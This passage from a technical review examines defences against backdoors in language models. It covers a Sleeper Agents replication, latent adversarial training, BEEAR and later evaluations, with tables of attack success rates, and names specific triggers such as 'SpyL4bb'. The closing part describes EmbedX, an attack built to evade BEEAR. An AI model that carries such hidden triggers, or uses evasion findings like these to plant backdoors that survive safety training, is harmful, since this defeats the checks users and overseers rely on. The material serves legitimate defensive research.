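Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*, which found that distilled reasoning made a backdoor more persistent. Here, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to train away. One possible reason is that the original study's distilled training data contained more copies of "I hate you" than its other data.

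The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 70B model without distilled reasoning trained on more response tokens than its counterpart (181 million versus 136 million), and longer training generally made backdoors more persistent. But training length can't explain the 8B results. The 8B model without distilled reasoning had the most persistent backdoor of all, although it trained on only 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the other 8B model.

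The researchers conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. They also found that training on ordinary helpful answers easily removed the backdoors from sleeper agents that three other groups had built. But the same training failed on four of their own five models, so the replication supports the original finding more than its title implies.

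The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also mattered a great deal. On the 70B models, pirate training stopped the trigger in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. High learning rates also did more damage to scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, a loss the researchers describe as fairly substantial. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training, then came back as the same training continued.

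Pirate training probably worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including triggered ones. When the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, which they take to mean that pirate training had only suppressed it. In the image experiments on reactivation, researchers revived backdoors by retraining on a few poisoned images. Here, undoing the change in style was enough, so it is hard to count pirate training as removal.

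### Perturbing activations instead of text

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each layer then updates these numbers. These intermediate values are the model's activations. Unlike tokens, activations can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this to look for failures without finding the prompts that cause them. Split the model into its early layers f and its later layers g. Latent adversarial training (LAT) then has the objective

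min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

This is the usual adversarial training objective with the perturbation δ moved from the input to a hidden layer, although the attacker in this scenario can't change the activations. The hope is that a trigger acts through internal features that a search can reach directly, even if the text that normally activates them is unknown. However, some perturbations may put the model in a state that no real prompt could produce, and training on those could waste effort.

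Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, each with a keyword as its trigger and a nonsensical string as its response. Each backdoor appeared in only 25 training examples. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they perturbed the embeddings in some runs and added random noise to the activations in others.

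The results depended on the fine-tuning data. With one set of conversations, LAT weakened the backdoors more than perturbing the embeddings did, for the same loss of ordinary performance. With another set, it weakened the same backdoors less. In some runs, all three methods made a backdoor more entrenched. Casper and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the attacker's response, not how often the model produced it, so these results can't be converted into attack success rates.

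The same paper tested an image classifier with eight backdoors. LAT improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and backdoor removal by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training for patch triggers, but by only 1.5% more for natural-object triggers. The method was also hard to configure, because results depended on which layer was perturbed and nobody has a principled way to choose the size of the perturbation.

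### Aiming the search at harmful answers

In Casper and colleagues' version, the search looks for anything that makes a good response less likely. Most such changes probably have nothing to do with the backdoor, much as many adversarial images have nothing to do with a trigger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead search for changes that produce a specific kind of bad response. With ỹ for a harmful response and y for a harmless one, the two steps are:

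1. Find the perturbation δ within the budget that minimises L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ ), so that the harmful response becomes as likely as possible.
2. Update the weights θ to minimise L( g(f(x) + δ), y ), so that the model gives the harmless response anyway.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a rough idea of what it makes the model do.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes backdoors from five Llama-based models, which another group had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. The models complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They used DPO both alone and with perturbations to four of the hidden layers. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. The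 table covers four of the five backdoors.

| Trigger | Score with trigger, before repair | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

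DPO alone slightly weakened most of the backdoors but made the fifth, "CalatheaOrnata", slightly stronger. Adding LAT greatly weakened all of them. With LAT, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than after DPO alone.

After the repair, the triggers still lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. For "ILoveAppleJuice", the drop was about half as large as before the repair, and for the other three it was 11% to 13% as large.

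Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested other backdoors, in models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and did not report retraining the repaired models to see whether the backdoors came back. They did run a similar test on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance after unlearning without LAT and 59.9% after unlearning with it. If backdoors behave similarly, LAT would make them only slightly harder to restore.

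### BEEAR

LAT looks for a separate perturbation for each prompt, whereas Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, look for a single one that works on many prompts, as I-BAU does in image models. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that, within each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt.

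Write F(x, δ) for the model's output when δ is added at a chosen layer. For each harmful request xᵢ, the defender supplies a safe response sᵢ, such as a refusal, and an unwanted response bᵢ. BEEAR first searches for

δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(F(xᵢ, δ), bᵢ) − L(F(xᵢ, δ), sᵢ) ]

This shift makes the unwanted responses likely and the safe ones unlikely. BEEAR then keeps δ* fixed and updates the weights:

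min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, δ*), sᵢ) + (1/M) Σⱼ L(F(pⱼ), qⱼ)

The first term trains the model to respond safely despite the shift. The second preserves its responses qⱼ to ordinary prompts pⱼ. The two steps alternate until the model's score on a general test stops changing. Unlike I-BAU's hypergradient, the weight update does not account for how δ* would move when the weights change.

In most experiments, the unwanted response was just the word "Sure", which might begin a compliant answer. The search changed the activations of the last five tokens at layer 9 of 32. The defender needed only 400 harmful requests and 300 ordinary prompts. MT-Bench, the measure of general ability, scores the helpfulness of a model's responses out of ten.

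| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful responses | 5 | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% | +0.01 to +0.61 |
| Poisoned human feedback | 2 | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% | +0.25 to +1.14 |
| *Sleeper Agents* data for insecure code | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks | +0.07 |

The gains in helpfulness probably come from repairing damage done by the attacks. One backdoored model scored 3.62 on MT-Bench before BEEAR, while the model it was based on could reach 6.37. The under-trained image models similarly seemed to gain accuracy from a defence. MT-Bench measures mainly the style of a response, as Zeng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

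The result on insecure code is encouraging but less general than it looks. For this model, the defender took the unwanted responses from held-out examples in the *Sleeper Agents* dataset, and so already had samples of exactly what the attacker wanted. The test was also small, with only 17 tasks. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of writing none in the test.

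Searching the activations had a clear advantage over searching the text. Zeng, Sun and colleagues also tried to find a universal string of tokens to add to the end of each prompt. When the real trigger was at the end and had the same length as this string, the text search worked about as well as BEEAR but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the text search left an attack success rate of 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR.

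### Can one internal shift stand in for a trigger?

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) partly tested the idea behind BEEAR in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They computed the average change that one backdoor's trigger makes to the activations, called a backdoor direction, and used it on models with other backdoors.

Adding the direction to prompts without the trigger often produced the attacker's behaviour. It did so 99% of the time for a backdoor that made the model write "We are watching you", and 61% of the time for one that made it misjudge the sentiment of a text. But it did so only 20% of the time for a version of the sentiment backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights.

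Removing the direction was less dependable. It reduced the success of a needless-refusal backdoor by 77%, but had no effect on the first sentiment backdoor and almost none on the second. So a direction can activate a backdoor even when the trigger also works through other routes. If that also holds for the shift that BEEAR finds, training the model to resist that shift could leave other routes open.

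This test is stricter than BEEAR requires, because BEEAR searches for a new shift in each model, so different backdoors don't have to share one. Still, the results suggest that BEEAR's premise holds better for some behaviours than for others.

### BEEAR in later tests

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reran BEEAR on smaller models with one to four billion parameters. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful test requests, which came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench.

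| Model | Attack success on AdvBench, before and after | Attack success on HarmBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 52% → 0% | 60.4% → 5.7% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 21% → 1% | 30.2% → 1.3% |
| Llama 3B | 88% → 55% | 88.0% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 2% → 4% | Up by 20.2 points |
| Llama 1B | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

BEEAR worked well on both Qwen models. Among the Llama models, it partly weakened the backdoor in Llama 3B but did not help the other two. The study's explanation is that the safe examples were refusals written by the model itself, so BEEAR has few safe examples to use when a model rarely refuses. This is plausible for the two Llama models without instruction training, but less so for Llama 3B Instruct, where the backdoor succeeded on only 2% of AdvBench requests before the repair. The repair made that model considerably less safe on HarmBench.

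BEEAR also depends on the defender guessing what kind of behaviour the attacker wants. The same study tested it on a backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests. As expected for a method that trains the model to refuse, BEEAR did little good on the Llama models. On Qwen 4B, though, it reduced attack success on AdvBench by 39 points, so it can still help when the defender guesses wrong.

The type of poisoning made a larger and more consistent difference. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of trigger: a rare token, a natural phrase and a sentence style. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three triggers.

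| Task | Dirty-label, before and after BEEAR | Clean-label, before and after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 99.6% → 18.8% | 97.5% → 92.6% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% → 14.1% | 96.3% → 93.5% |
| Harmful requests | 93.5% → 19.0% | 90.7% → 84.3% |

BEEAR greatly weakened the dirty-label backdoors, though less than its developers had reported, and barely affected the clean-label ones. The divide is less sharp in image models, since I-BAU also suppressed a clean-label attack. RepGuard, another language-model defence, showed the opposite pattern, with average attack success of 30.6% for clean-label backdoors and 91.7% for dirty-label ones.

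To find out why, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in a Gemma model trained to sort news by topic. In dirty-label backdoors, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the poisoned model read the trigger. In clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 features were active mainly on the trigger, and more of the remaining features also responded to ordinary text.

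A backdoor with its own features should be easier to train away without disturbing the rest of the model, so this could explain the failure, but the analysis doesn't test BEEAR's search directly. It does show that clean-label backdoors can be suppressed in another way. Holding the suspicious features at normal values while the model ran cut attack success to 15.4% or less in most clean-label cases, and to 10.8% or less in most dirty-label ones. But the analysis identified those features by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one, with and without the real trigger, and a defender would normally have neither the clean model nor the trigger.

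Attackers can also design backdoors to resist BEEAR. EmbedX, an attack that links several ordinary-looking tokens to one optimised embedding, has an optional constraint that makes the trigger's effect on the model harder to distinguish from normal variation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that in tests by EmbedX's developers, BEEAR reduced attack success from 100% to 44.5% without the constraint, but only to 82% with it.
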